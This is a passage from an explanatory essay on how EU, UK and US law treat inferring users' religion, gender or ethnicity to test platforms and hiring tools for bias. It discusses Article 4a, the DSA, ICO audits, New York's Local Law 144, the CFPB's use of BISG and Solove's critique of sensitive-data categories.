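| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends | Set a deletion date before starting |
| Written reasons | Record why the labels were strictly necessary |

The processing must be "strictly necessary". Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators reinstated this standard during the legislative process. Very inaccurate labels might not meet it, since sensitive data that are too inaccurate to reveal a gap are hardly necessary. A validation sample would help a team show that its labels are accurate enough to reveal one.

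Article 4a's condition on other parties would complicate a design like Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, in which an outside partner sees the photos and assigns race. A contractor that acts only on the company's instructions might not count as another party, but the article does not define the term. An independent auditor would have more difficulty. The condition reduces the risk of a leak, but it also favours companies that audit themselves over outsiders whom the public might trust more.

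Researchers who neither provide nor use the network's program probably cannot rely on Article 4a to audit it, and would need the GDPR's research exception. The extension to other AI systems also does not require anyone to look for bias, so a network may still choose not to.

A separate omnibus would amend the GDPR itself. On 1 July 2026, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that this omnibus still had to go through the legislative process.

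### Advertising, and researchers' access to platform data

If the network kept the religion labels after the test, it could not use them to sell advertising in the EU. Article 26 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, forbids platforms to show users advertisements based on profiling that uses special-category data, even if users consent. The rule uses the GDPR's list of special categories, which does not include gender, so it does not stop platforms from targeting advertisements by gender, although equality law may.

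The rule has already led LinkedIn to restrict advertisers' ability to target people through sensitive characteristics, after civil society groups complained about the practice. EUbusiness reports that the restriction covers only advertisements aimed at people in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

The DSA might also let outside researchers obtain data on personal attributes instead of guessing them. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The first covers publicly accessible data, so it adds little to the names, photos and biographies they already have. The second lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data to study systemic risks, including risks to the right to non-discrimination. Detailed rules that took effect in October 2025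 list profile information and data on advertising and profiling as examples of what these researchers may request.

Vetted researchers could therefore ask Facebook for the gender that users gave at sign-up, or ask another platform for the gender it inferred to sell advertising, though the inferred gender would only be the platform's guess. They would need to explain why they need individual records and how they would protect those records.

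Access is much less likely to help with religion. A platform that does not have the data can ask the regulator to amend the request, and Article 40 does not require the platform to collect or infer anything new. The researchers could still request the missing outcomes, such as how often the network displayed each post, and combine them with their own religion labels, but they would need an exception under Article 9 for those labels.

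### The UK: asking instead of guessing

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, but the 2024 pharmacy ruling does not apply there, as Mondaq's *May you inadvertently be processing special category data?* explains. In its separate guidance on inferences, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, considers how certain an inference is and whether the organisation draws it deliberately. A team that labels religion on purpose would struggle to argue that it is not processing special-category data.

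Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited developers and providers of AI hiring tools, with their agreement, according to BCLP's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). Some of the tools predicted candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from just a name. The ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report* concluded that this information "is not accurate enough to monitor bias effectively". Providers had often processed it without a lawful basis and without candidates' knowledge. Cloisters' *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO's recent audit outcomes report* adds that some had not treated inferred ethnicity as special-category data. The ICO (2024) told these providers to collect accurate information directly from candidates.

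The ICO's view on accuracy is too sweeping as a general claim about inference, because accuracy depends on the group and the evidence. It is more convincing for ethnicity in Britain, where many people of Caribbean descent have English surnames. The objections about secrecy and the missing legal basis would apply even if every label were correct. But an employer can put an optional question on an application form, while researchers studying strangers' public profiles may have no practical way to ask. The audit also excluded generative AI and tools that process biometric data (Inside Global Tech, *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools*, 2024), so it did not test how well a language model labels names or any program labels faces.

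The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation where this is necessary to check whether groups receive equal treatment. They may not use the data for decisions about a particular person, or process it in a way that is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. They must also stop processing a person's data if that person objects in writing. The team's plan fits this purpose well, but users can object only if they know about it.

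The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law in Britain, worked with LinkedIn in 2026 on advertisers who select an audience by employer, education or group membership. These attributes look neutral but can act as proxies for gender. The ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, which announces a talk by the EHRC official who worked with LinkedIn, explains how they can steer women towards care or administrative jobs and men towards better-paid technical ones. If a job advertisement goes only to members of an engineering group that is 90% male, few women will see it, even though nobody has labelled anyone's gender.

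The announcement lists fairness testing, transparency and ways to report problems as subjects of the EHRC's work. To test whether women see fewer of the technical jobs, LinkedIn would need to know or estimate which members are women. The ICO's advice to recruiters points to asking members their gender, but only those willing to share it would answer.

### The United States: hiring audits and loans

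The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, so the rules depend on the state and the industry. A few rules address inference directly. Colorado's privacy regulations, for example, usually require consent for "sensitive data inferences", which include inferred religious beliefs.

New York City's guidance on hiring audits does not let auditors infer or impute missing demographic data. Under the city's Local Law 144, employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 20% of women and 25% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. Auditors leave out people whose category is unknown and report how many there were,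 or use test data if the employer's records are insufficient.

This prevents auditors from using poor labels to hide a gap, but it can leave them with an unrepresentative group. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 applicants and only 400 state their sex. The ratio of 0.8 could come entirely from those 400, and the tool might treat the other 600 differently. The law also does not require auditors to calculate ratios by religion, so it would not help our team test how Muslims fare.

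Outside mortgages, US lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race, so the CFPB used BISG, which estimates race from surname and address, in its cases against car lenders. The method has since lost much of its role in federal supervision. In 2018 Congress overturned the CFPB's 2013 guidance on discrimination in car lending. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact, which is harm to a group from a practice that may not be intentionally discriminatory. The same month, the CFPB ruled out bias cases based solely on statistical evidence in an internal memo, and in November it proposed removing disparate impact from its lending rules.

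A gap measured with BISG is statistical evidence, so under this policy the CFPB could not base a case on it alone. None of these measures bans BISG itself, so lenders can still use it to test their own models. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have shown interest in similar estimates, so states may continue to use them.

### Does inference make "sensitive data" meaningless?

Most of these rules depend on a list of sensitive categories. Solove, a US scholar of privacy law, argues in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026) that AI makes such lists nearly unworkable. Solove reasons that if the law protects only what people state about themselves, a company can infer their religion instead of asking. But if the law also protects any data from which somebody could infer religion, names, addresses and shopping lists become sensitive, and the special rules apply to almost everything.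 The Court of Justice's broad reading moves EU law towards the second outcome.

Solove also argues that inference undermines consent, because people who agree to share a shopping history do not know what it will reveal. The retailer Target, for example, worked out which customers were pregnant from purchases such as unscented lotion and vitamins. This objection is stronger against laws that rely on consent than against the GDPR as a whole, which has other legal bases and requires organisations to have a fair purpose and limit the data they use.

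Some of Solove's evidence is weaker than it looks. He reports that researchers could identify people's race from their Facebook likes 95% of the time and their party 85% of the time. These figures come from a 2013 study that measured how often a program, given one user from each of two groups, could tell which was which. Labelling one user at a time is harder, especially when one group is small.

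Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) dispute the idea that AI can infer everything from everything. Their paper predates Solove's essay but partly answers it. If many claimed inferences are poor or meaningless, then not all data are sensitive, and the category of sensitive data still has some use. This argument is weakest for names in countries where they reliably reveal religion. Under EU law even a wrong inference counts as sensitive data, so showing that a program is inaccurate would not exempt its output.

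The dilemma is also less severe for the team than for a company that only stores names, because a regulator can easily recognise a column headed "religion" but may not know whether to treat an ordinary customer list as sensitive. The law can regulate both the act of labelling and the use of the labels. EU law already partly does this, by allowing a network to process a religion label to correct bias but not to use the same label to target advertisements.

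In earlier work, Solove proposed dropping the list and regulating data according to the harm and risk of each use. Regulators would then have to judge many more cases individually, and companies would find the results harder to predict. But this approach could protect data that the list omits. If the network's labels leaked, a trans user might suffer as much from an exposed gender label as a Muslim user from an exposed religion label, yet Article 4a's safeguards would normally cover only the religion label.
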